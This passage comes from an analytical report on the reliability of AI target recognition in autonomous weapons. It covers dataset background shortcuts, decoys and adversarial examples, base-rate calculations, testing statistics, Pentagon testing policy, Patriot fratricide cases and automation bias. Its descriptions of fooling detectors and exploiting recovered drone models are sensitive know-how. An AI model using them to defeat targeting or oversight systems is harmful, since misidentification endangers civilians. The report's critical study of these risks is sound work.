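The clearest evidence comes from MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been a standard test for more than 25 years. Modern networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 percent of the images. Shaya blanked out a large square in the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and then trained and tested a network on these images. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A network given only a square around the vehicle scored 98.5 percent, so the surrounding ground wasn't needed for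 a high score, but it was enough to identify the vehicle in most images.

Researchers have known about this flaw since about 2004. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the people who collected MSTAR often photographed every example of a vehicle type against the same background. It cites an earlier network that trained only on the background and scored over 40 percent. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) finds that images of the same type also have similar ground texture and similar contrast between ground and vehicle. These patterns are hard for a person to see, which helps explain why the flawed test stayed in use for so long.

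ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicles, covers several sites and was meant to be harder. But with the vehicles removed from the images, Shaya's network still got 63.3 percent of the standard test right, and SARATR-X got 67.5 percent. The two networks scored almost the same on the complete images, so the usual scores don't show this difference.

At unfamiliar sites, the background made the network less accurate. Accuracy rose from 22.8 to 30.8 percent when the network trained and tested on images that showed only the vehicle and a little ground around it. That recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points the network had lost at the new sites, so developers who fix the background problem should expect most of the loss to remain. Some ground was still visible in the images, and the sites may have differed in other ways that changed how the vehicles themselves looked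 to the radar.

If a weapon's detector relies on background cues, it may mistake a tractor on a muddy track for a tank and overlook a tank in a supermarket car park. This may be why Maven was less successful in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, though the people may simply have been harder to see against the jungle. A developer can check for such cues by blanking out the targets in a set of test images. If a model trained on such images can still tell which ones contained tanks, it is relying on something other than the tanks.

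### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial examples

Snow can confuse a drone by chance, but an enemy can also deceive it on purpose. Camouflage makes a target look like its surroundings, while decoys are worthless objects made to look like targets. Both also fool people, and armies used them long before machine learning. A detector can mistake an inflatable tank for a real one because its developers trained it to respond to appearance.

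Adversarial examples exploit a weakness more specific to neural networks. They contain a pattern calculated to push a model towards a wrong answer, often without changing what a person sees. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle with such a pattern on its shell. They photographed it from 100 viewpoints, and a person could easily see that it was a turtle in every picture. A standard image classifier called it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

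It is harder to tell how well such tricks would work in war. The American research organisation RAND studied adversarial attacks on military recognition systems. In many of its experiments, it fed altered images straight into the computer and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, which it describes as the best case for the attacker. A painted pattern on a real vehicle also has to work despite mud, distance, changing light and a poor camera. RAND stresses that success rates depend on the model and the attack, and that it explored only a few of the possible combinations. Its figures therefore don't show how likely a given weapon is to be fooled.

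An enemy could more plausibly get full knowledge of the model from cheap drones than from most military equipment, because armies lose these drones over enemy territory every day. An enemy who recovers an unencrypted computer, as Ukrainian officials say they did in Zaporizhzhia, can study the model and test ways to fool it. The drone's makers can respond by encrypting the computer or retraining the model, and a pattern that fooled the old model may not fool the new one.

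Decoys and camouflage endanger civilians in different ways. A weapon that mistakes a decoy for a tank wastes its warhead, and the explosion may kill people if the decoy stands beside a house rather than in an empty field. Good camouflage makes the weapon fail to detect real targets, which gives commanders a reason to lower the confidence threshold. A lower threshold makes the weapon more likely to mistake civilian vehicles for targets.

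Still, attempts to deceive these systems are probably a smaller problem at present than ordinary changes in their surroundings. Without any attempt to deceive it, Shaya's network lost three-quarters of its accuracy when the scenery changed.

### The same detector in two places

Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of the combatants it sees and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, which is much better than the detectors above did in unfamiliar places. An armed force uses it over a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants. It flags 95 of the combatants and 198 of the other 9,900 people. Only 95 of the 293 people it flags, or about 32 percent, are combatants.

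If the armed force uses the same detector where 9,000 of the 10,000 people are combatants, it flags 8,550 of the combatants and 20 of the 1,000 others, so more than 99 percent of the people it flags are combatants. The only change is the base rate, meaning the share of combatants among the people present, which has gone from 1 percent to 90 percent.

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are combatants |
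|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 9,000 | 8,550 | 20 | 99.8% |

There is a quick way to do this calculation for any place. Divide the detection rate by the false-alarm rate, here 95 by 2, to get 47.5. Then multiply by the ratio of combatants to others:

(combatants flagged ÷ others flagged) = (95% ÷ 2%) × (combatants ÷ others)

The detector is 47.5 times as likely to flag a combatant as it is to flag someone else, but the town has 99 other people for every combatant. It therefore flags about two other people for every combatant it flags (99 / 47.5 ≈ 2.1).

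The detector might therefore be acceptable over a trench line that civilians left months ago and plainly unacceptable over a town. A maker's claim of "95 percent accuracy" is of little use to a commander without the false-alarm rate and a realistic estimate of who is in the area. The base rate can also change in the same place over time, as it would on the Korean border if an invasion began.

American planners apply similar reasoning at sea. Manson told Bateman that people had argued to her that if a war has begun and commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, forces could use algorithms there that can detect a vessel but not identify it. She said they would tolerate less risk on land, especially in a city. The argument is sound if civilian vessels really have left, but fishing crews don't always hear a warning or have the fuel to leave.

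Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that Maven's first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. One of these accounts may be mistaken, but both could be true. If footage contains 100 people and vehicles, a model might find 80 of them and also wrongly mark 100 of the many thousands of rocks and trees. It would have found 80 percent of the real objects, but 56 percent of its detections would be wrong. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the early models made this kind of error in Afghanistan, where they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

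According to the same review, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area also held 100 Russian vehicles and Maven found them all, only one detection in eleven would be correct. Analysts can discard the false detections if they have time, but a drone that attacked whatever it detected would attack those too.

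A high share of correct targets doesn't make the detector any safer for a particular civilian. In the example, each civilian has a 2 percent chance of being flagged, whether in a town or at a trench line. Far fewer civilians are flagged at the trench line because far fewer are there. The example also assumes that the rates of 95 and 2 percent hold everywhere, which the earlier experiments give little reason to expect. If an armed force moves a detector from a front line in summer to a town in winter, there may be more civilians in view, and the detector may also wrongly flag a larger share of them.

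### Every copy makes the same mistake

An armed force may put the same model on thousands of drones. If one copy misidentifies a vehicle, every other copy given the same image will make the same mistake. Soldiers differ in eyesight, experience, mood and position, so when one misjudges a vehicle, another may not.

Suppose a city runs 40 buses of the same design. If 40 soldiers each see one bus and have an independent 2 percent chance of mistaking it for an army vehicle, on average fewer than one of them will make that mistake. If a group of drones share a detector that misclassifies that design, all 40 buses are in danger. Averaged over many cities, the soldiers and the drones might make the same number of mistakes, but the drones might make none for months and then dozens in an afternoon.

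Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If three observers each wrongly flag 2 percent of civilians and their errors are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags only about one civilian in 850. Three copies of one model looking at the same picture make the same errors, so their vote still wrongly flags one in 50. Three drones with the same model do slightly better, because each sees the object from a different place.

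Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared mistakes, because the developers may start from the same open-source model or train on the same footage. In Shaya's experiments, two networks with quite different origins both used the ground as a clue, and both failed at the new sites. The published averages don't show whether they failed on the same images, but there is clearly a risk that they did.

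Human errors aren't fully independent either. A platoon that has heard the enemy is using white vans will be quick to suspect every white van, and a false intelligence report can mislead a whole headquarters. But human errors are less closely linked than the weapons' errors, because soldiers on the spot can see for themselves that a van is full of children, and some of them will ignore the report.

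Developers can correct a shared error everywhere at once. After Maven's contractors retrained a model, every user could have the new version, whereas an army can't quickly correct a bad habit in thousands of soldiers. But somebody first has to notice the mistake, which may take a long time if the drones attack without a radio link. An update can also introduce a new mistake into the whole fleet.

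### Better models, more sensors and human error

Target recognition does improve. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's models in Somalia in 2017 labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that by 2022 the same project was finding more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine in a single day. Much of the progress came from the selection of algorithms and the data used to train them. The team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and training a single one could take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

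Moving this ability onto a weapon has proved harder. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she had investigated. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, a very large object on a plain background. She attributed part of the failure to late deliveries, quarrels between offices and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so it is only partly evidence about recognition itself. Wood and colleagues regard reliability and the likelihood of mistakes as the main concerns for weapons that choose a target only in the last stretch, both of which engineering can improve.

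Combining sensors is the most promising remedy. Snow that confuses a camera may leave a radar image largely unaffected, and a thermal camera can show that a plywood tank has no warm engine. Suppose the weapon in the earlier example of a town with 100 combatants flags someone only if two different sensors both do. If each sensor has the rates given above and their errors are independent, together they flag 90 combatants and only about four others, so 96 percent of the people flagged are combatants. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, they flag 99 others, and the share drops to 48 percent. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the sensors fail for different reasons. For example, two cameras that have both learned to associate combatants with trenches will both flag a farmer in a ditch.

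A second sensor also adds weight and cost, which matter more for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars than for a ship. Even several sensors together cannot detect that a man with a rifle is a policeman.

Vehicles are easier to recognize than people because they are larger and rigid and come in a limited number of designs. A developer can avoid many of the worst errors by restricting a weapon to tanks and rocket launchers, which have few civilian lookalikes. The restriction is much less useful once the list of targets includes ordinary trucks.

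Human shooters also make mistakes, as defenders of these systems point out. The soldiers in Bloomberg's figures failed to identify about one tank in six. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second. Kraus mentions a raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

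A detector that finds people quickly can therefore save lives when it is used as a warning. In the shepherd's case, it only had to find a person, and the analysts would have decided what his presence meant. An autonomous weapon that fired in response to the same detection would have endangered him.

Some of Maven's supporters go much further. Kraus quotes a member of the team, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, as saying that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another blamed the delay in adopting Maven for a drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Both men had worked on Maven, and nobody can test whether it would have prevented that strike. The Bloomberg figures contradict the claim that the machine can't be worse than a human, since it was worse than soldiers at identifying tanks, and far worse in snow. Those figures are now about two years old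 and current models may have closed the gap, but nobody has published a comparison of people and machines on the same targets in the same conditions that would confirm it.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that it always left the final decision to strike to a human operator, and one said it did this to protect civilians. The companies have an interest in sounding responsible, and their customers can change how a drone works. But companies that wanted to sell full autonomy would have had a strong incentive to claim that their detectors no longer needed a human check.

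## Can testing show that such a weapon is reliable enough?

It takes far more trials to show that a weapon rarely fails than to discover that it fails often. If a detector mistakes 20 of 100 civilian trucks for army trucks, testers will quickly see the problem. If it makes no mistakes in 100 trials, it may still be unreliable, because a detector that makes one mistake in 200 encounters on average has about a 60 percent chance of the same result.

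### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has the same chance of failing, p, in every trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high p could be before a clean run would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw that line at a 5 percent chance, which gives the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

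p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 percent. The true rate may be much lower, but a weapon that failed 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

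The table applies these bounds to the earlier example of a town with 9,900 noncombatants. A trial is one encounter with a noncombatant, and a failure is wrongly flagging that person as a target.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | People wrongly flagged in the town at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Collecting 30,000 independent encounters is much harder than running a detector on 30,000 images. An hour of video contains 108,000 frames, but if they show only 40 different trucks, the hour counts as closer to 40 trials, because successive frames of one truck are not independent. Flying 1,000 drones with the same model past one parked bus adds little evidence for the same reason.

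### When clean trials mislead

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what the weapon will meet in use. Suppose a weapon passes 300 trials in summer, and a tenth of its encounters in the war happen in snow. The trials put an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate in summer but no bound on its rate in snow. If it failed every time in snow, its overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9 percent.

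Testers can try each combination of conditions separately, but the number of trials grows quickly. Four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and three viewing angles make 60 combinations. Running 300 trials in each would take 18,000 trials, and even if the weapon never failed, its true failure rate in any one combination could still be 1 percent.

An enemy makes the test sample even less representative of combat. Someone who discovers that a certain pattern of netting hides a tank, or that a certain decoy attracts the weapon, will use it as often as possible, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore requires confidence that these weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025)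 recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but if the testers find none, they have shown only that they could not fool the weapon in the time they had, and an enemy may have more time.

Retraining creates another problem. It changes the network's weights, so the earlier trials were of a different model. Adding data can make a model worse at some tasks, as adding steep-angle images did in Shaya's radar experiment. A developer who retrained a model every two weeks and wanted to show each time that it failed less than once in 10,000 encounters would need more than 2,100 trials a day, all without a failure.

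The old results still have some value, since a slightly adjusted model will probably behave much like its predecessor. Developers can also run each new version on a stored set of test images and check whether it does worse on any of them. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes, those images gradually become less informative, so someone else needs to keep a set that the developers never see.

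### What simulation and proof can add

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters overnight, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, such as children running between soldiers. But the weapon's failure rate in the simulator may differ from its rate in the real world. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, wants testers to validate simulations with live data. They could, for example, stage 200 encounters on a test range, recreate them in the simulator and compare the results. If the results agree, the simulator is probably a fair guide to common mistakes. But 200 live trials are too few to check whether the simulator reproduces a failure that happens once in 10,000 encounters.

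The same office warns that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately cover the complexity of AI models, so testers also need simulation. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, concludes that even together, simulations and operational trials give only a partial picture of how such systems fail. A model's opacity can also make it hard for engineers to find the cause of a failure.

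Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input. It suits the simple parts of a weapon. For example, an engineer might prove that the engagement rule never sends a firing command when the recorded position is outside a permitted area. The weapon could still fire outside that area if a false satellite signal made the recorded position wrong.

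Goussac and Boulanin report that such methods are hard to apply to machine learning. For a small enough network, engineers can sometimes prove that changing every pixel of a particular image by a tiny amount will not change the label. They can't prove that the network never labels an ambulance as an army truck, because that would require a mathematical definition of which images show an ambulance. Nobody can write one, which is largely why the weapon uses a learned detector.

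The Pentagon's guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the system and intervenes if the system breaks a limit. Engineers can check the simpler program more thoroughly than the network. It can make a drone turn back at a boundary or abandon an attack after ten minutes, which reduces the number of people a faulty detector can endanger. But it can't recognise a mistaken target inside the boundary unless it has an independent way to identify targets.

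### What the Pentagon requires

The directive's testing rules apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons within its scope, however the armed forces buy them. Developers must check the hardware and software, hold realistic trials, look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that they can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. After the first operational tests, any further change needs "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. These officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what they approved.

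The directive thus treats retraining as a reason to test again, but officials judge how much testing is appropriate and which changes are substantial. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that the Pentagon now requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, where it previously required them to "ensure" that the weapon worked as intended. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, since no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. However, the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It similarly defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives",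 and assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

Whether a strike counts as a failure also depends on intent. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. If a commander mistakes a civilian fuel depot for a military one and the weapon destroys it, the weapon has worked correctly by this definition.

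These rules may be about to change. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April, envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the armed forces adopted such systems, test results would matter more because nobody would check each attack beforehand.

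### Fewer independent testers

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building a weapon. Operational testing tries it in realistic conditions to see whether it would be useful in combat. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that this is a different question from whether the weapon meets its technical specifications. The military services run much of this testing themselves. DOT&E, which has no weapon of its own to sell or defend, checks their work for the largest programmes and any others on its oversight list.

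In December 2024 the Pentagon's testing office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by more than half. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the order, which allowed it 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to POGO, a campaign group, Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

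He gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he wrote that these hindered the rapid deployment of the best weapons. Soldiers may indeed go without a useful weapon while slow testing continues. But a later audit does not support the idea that the office lost only redundant work.

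The audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. It shows that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group had 19 posts before the cuts and five in January. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

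GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes outside the largest category, such as those on a faster buying route. A purchase of cheap autonomous drones may be too small to count as a major programme. The services would still have to test the drones under the directive, but possibly without independent oversight.

### When the software changes within weeks

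According to Goussac and Boulanin, representatives of the American companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. Military buyers are used to timelines of years or decades. In Ukraine, enemy countermeasures can erase an advantage within months, so a drone that spent two years in testing might be useless by the time it arrived.

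Ukrainian units can buy equipment directly through an online market run by Brave1, which lists more than 1,000 products. Goussac and Boulanin write that products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not plan to propose regulating military AI, because it wants rapid innovation. Crews do much of the testing at the front, where they try new versions and tell the makers what went wrong.

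Combat provides the realistic conditions that a test range lacks, but it is a poor way to measure wrongful attacks. Crews notice when a drone misses a tank, but they may never learn that it hit a farmer's van, especially if it had no radio link. A failed trial can also harm civilians who never agreed to take part. It would be safer to fly the drone without a warhead, or let the software mark targets while pilots make the decisions, and then have analysts check its choices against the video. Developers could collect data from thousands of encounters this way before anyone allowed the drone to attack by itself.

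In November 2025 the British defence ministry launched the AI Model Arena with the company Advai, as a standard test to compare models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Shared tests would make it quicker to recheck a model after retraining, but they would need regular updates as the enemy adapted.

The Pentagon now wants testing to keep pace with software too. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a new instruction that links operational evaluations to the automated systems programmers use to release updates. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth also ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must issue interim approvals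 when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay.

This is easier to defend for weapons that shoot at drones than for weapons that search for people or vehicles, because a mistake is less likely to kill someone. Even so, the rule on repeat reviews is safe for learned targeting only if officials count retraining as a change that may create new risk.

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states can buy military AI both quickly and carefully if they set their requirements before they ask for bids. A contract can specify what a supplier must prove, and the state needs its own experts or a trusted third party to check the supplier's claims. They offer little evidence that any state already does this well, and they acknowledge that it is hard to establish how states apply their principles in faster procurement. The proposal is still sensible, because a buyer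 who waits until after delivery to ask about error rates has much less power to insist on lower ones.

### Reliable enough by which standard?

Many supporters of autonomous weapons, including the Maven team member who said the machine "can't be worse than a human", compare them with soldiers. To support that claim, testers would have to show soldiers and the weapon the same scenes, give them the same time to decide, and count the civilians each would attack and the enemies each would miss. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 2 percent of scenes and the weapon in 1 percent, testers would need to test each on about 1,800 scenes to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the weapon was better. The soldiers would also need to be as tired and frightened as they are in war, which is hard to arrange. And the weapon may replace a drone pilot with time to look twice, who would be harder to outperform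 than a rifleman under fire.

Armed forces already accept that shells and missiles sometimes go astray, so autonomous weapons could be held to the same standard, but it is hard to test whether they meet it. Testers can fire a few hundred shells on a test range and measure how far they land from the aim point. The spread will be about the same in war if the gun, distance and wind are similar, whether the target is a tank or a bus. Goussac and Boulanin attribute the success of traditional testing to this kind of predictable behaviour. A finished neural network also usually produces the same output from the same image, but it almost never receives exactly the same image twice, and its errors depend on what is in front of it. To show that an autonomous weapon is as good as artillery, testers would need to compare the civilian harm from both in similar attacks and similar places. Some existing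 weapons also set a very low standard, such as landmines, which can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

The ICRC holds that a commander must be able to assess, when activating a weapon, whether its strikes will be lawful, which suggests that the standard should be predictability. A low average failure rate doesn't by itself make a weapon predictable. Suppose one weapon makes mistakes in 2 percent of encounters, always in snow, and another makes mistakes in 1 percent, with no discernible pattern. A commander can avoid the first weapon's mistakes by not using it in snow, but can't predict when the second will fail. Testers would need to report failure rates for each setting and the limits of the conditions they tested. They could also give commanders this information, ask them to predict what the weapon will attack in new scenes, and count how often the commanders are right.

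Predictability seems the most useful of these standards because commanders can act on it and it gives developers a reason to find out where their weapon fails. It still needs a limit on the failure rate, since a weapon could fail predictably but too often. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. If a state set a limit of one wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters, a supplier that had run 300 trials without a wrongful attack would have done about 1 percent of the necessary testing.

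## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments and manufacturers often answer criticism of these weapons by pointing out that a person approves each attack, or at least watches and can stop it. That makes a weapon safer only if the person notices when it has picked the wrong target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews supervising American Patriot air-defence missiles missed these mistakes, and the missiles destroyed two allied aircraft. Supervisors can catch mistakes, but they need enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, an understanding of where the machine fails, and the authority to refuse.

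### What a supervisor needs

In the earlier example of a town with 100 combatants, the detector flags 95 of them and 198 noncombatants. If a supervisor checks all 293 people and rejects nine in ten of the noncombatants, about 20 noncombatants remain flagged. If the supervisor rejects only half, 99 remain.

One supervisor who spent five minutes on each of the 293 people would need more than 24 hours to check them all. At 20 seconds each, it would take about an hour and 40 minutes, but the supervisor could do little more than glance at each picture. Adding drones also leaves less time for each decision. An operator who watches 20 drones, each proposing a target every two minutes, has six seconds per decision. Wood and colleagues expect pilots who command groups of uncrewed aircraft to face a greater mental load as the groups grow, and warn that armed forces may start to see the person as a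 bottleneck.

Supervisors also need independent information. If they see only the detector's box on the same blurred image, they have little basis for judging whether it is wrong. A second sensor or a radio report from nearby troops could help, but six seconds is too short to call another unit.

A supervisor who knows that a model does badly in snow can check its output more carefully when it snows. This is difficult with learned targeting, because the developers may not know all the model's weaknesses. Swarms are even harder to supervise. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's coordination may be too alien for people to oversee as it happens, so an operator might not be able to tell a fault from a clever manoeuvre.

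Operators also have to be free to refuse a strike without being punished if the target turns out to be real. A fast weapon with a human on the loop leaves them less freedom to refuse, because it fires if they hesitate.

If the radio link is lost, supervisors can no longer intervene, and people can influence the attack only through what they set before launch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions that make autonomy necessary are also those in which operators rely on it most and the models' weaknesses are most dangerous. The argument is convincing for fast attacks but applies less well to a lost link, because no operator is left to rely on the system. ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, but a law can more easily require an operator to be present than ensure that they pay attention.

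### How Patriot shot down two allied aircraft

Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so a human is on the loop. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. It classified objects by rules that engineers had written, so the 2003 cases are evidence about supervision but not about learned targeting.

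Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot air-defence system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded signal from friendly forces, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications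 equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The crew followed the rules of engagement. Their training emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew launching the missile but does not specify the firing mode, so a person may have approved the attack rather than merely failed to stop it.

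After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, the Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when several radars close together tracked the same aircraft.

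The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, but found an American F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. Commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the officer who made it either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

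### Were the crews to blame?

An army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The board also criticised the army, concluding that Patriot was too dangerous for crews with so little training.

Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It traces this bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. The army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned it in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, whose apparent success in the first Gulf War had made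 the army overconfident.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic because the army had prepared for heavy missile attacks. Instead, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny chance of misclassifying each aircraft could lead to a wrongful attack, as with the detector in the town. The board considered the missile defence a substantial success overall but wanted operators to have more control.

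*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the danger much, because the identification problems left them with too little time and information to overrule the system. This is persuasive for the F/A-18, since everyone could see the false track on the screen, but less so for the Tornado. Operators who knew the software could confuse a descending aircraft with a missile might have waited, although waiting would have risked their own lives if the missile had been real.

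Hawley concludes more broadly that people are very bad at monitoring a machine for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. The general who asked for his study described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An expert quoted by Breaking Defense says that approval from an inattentive supervisor is "the illusion of human judgment".

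This problem may get worse as detectors improve. A supervisor who has seen 999 correct targets in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, and has had no practice at recognising a wrong one. Multiplying the two error rates can therefore be misleading. If a detector is wrong once in 100 attacks and supervisors miss one error in ten during a short test, multiplying gives one uncaught error in 1,000 attacks. The true rate may be higher, because supervisors may miss a much larger share of errors when errors are rare.

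### How often do people follow a machine's advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how much people rely on AI, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, in which they were told whether each answer was right, they judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

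In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

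Participants changed their answer after 23 percent of recommendations, but that figure includes recommendations that agreed with their first answer. There were only two possible answers and about half of the advice was wrong, so about half of it must have contradicted the participant's first answer. If all the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answer after about 46 percent of disagreements.

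People with a moderate background in AI followed it most readily. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated how often people at each level would switch after receiving advice from the AI:

| Background in AI | Estimated chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Where switching peaked | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

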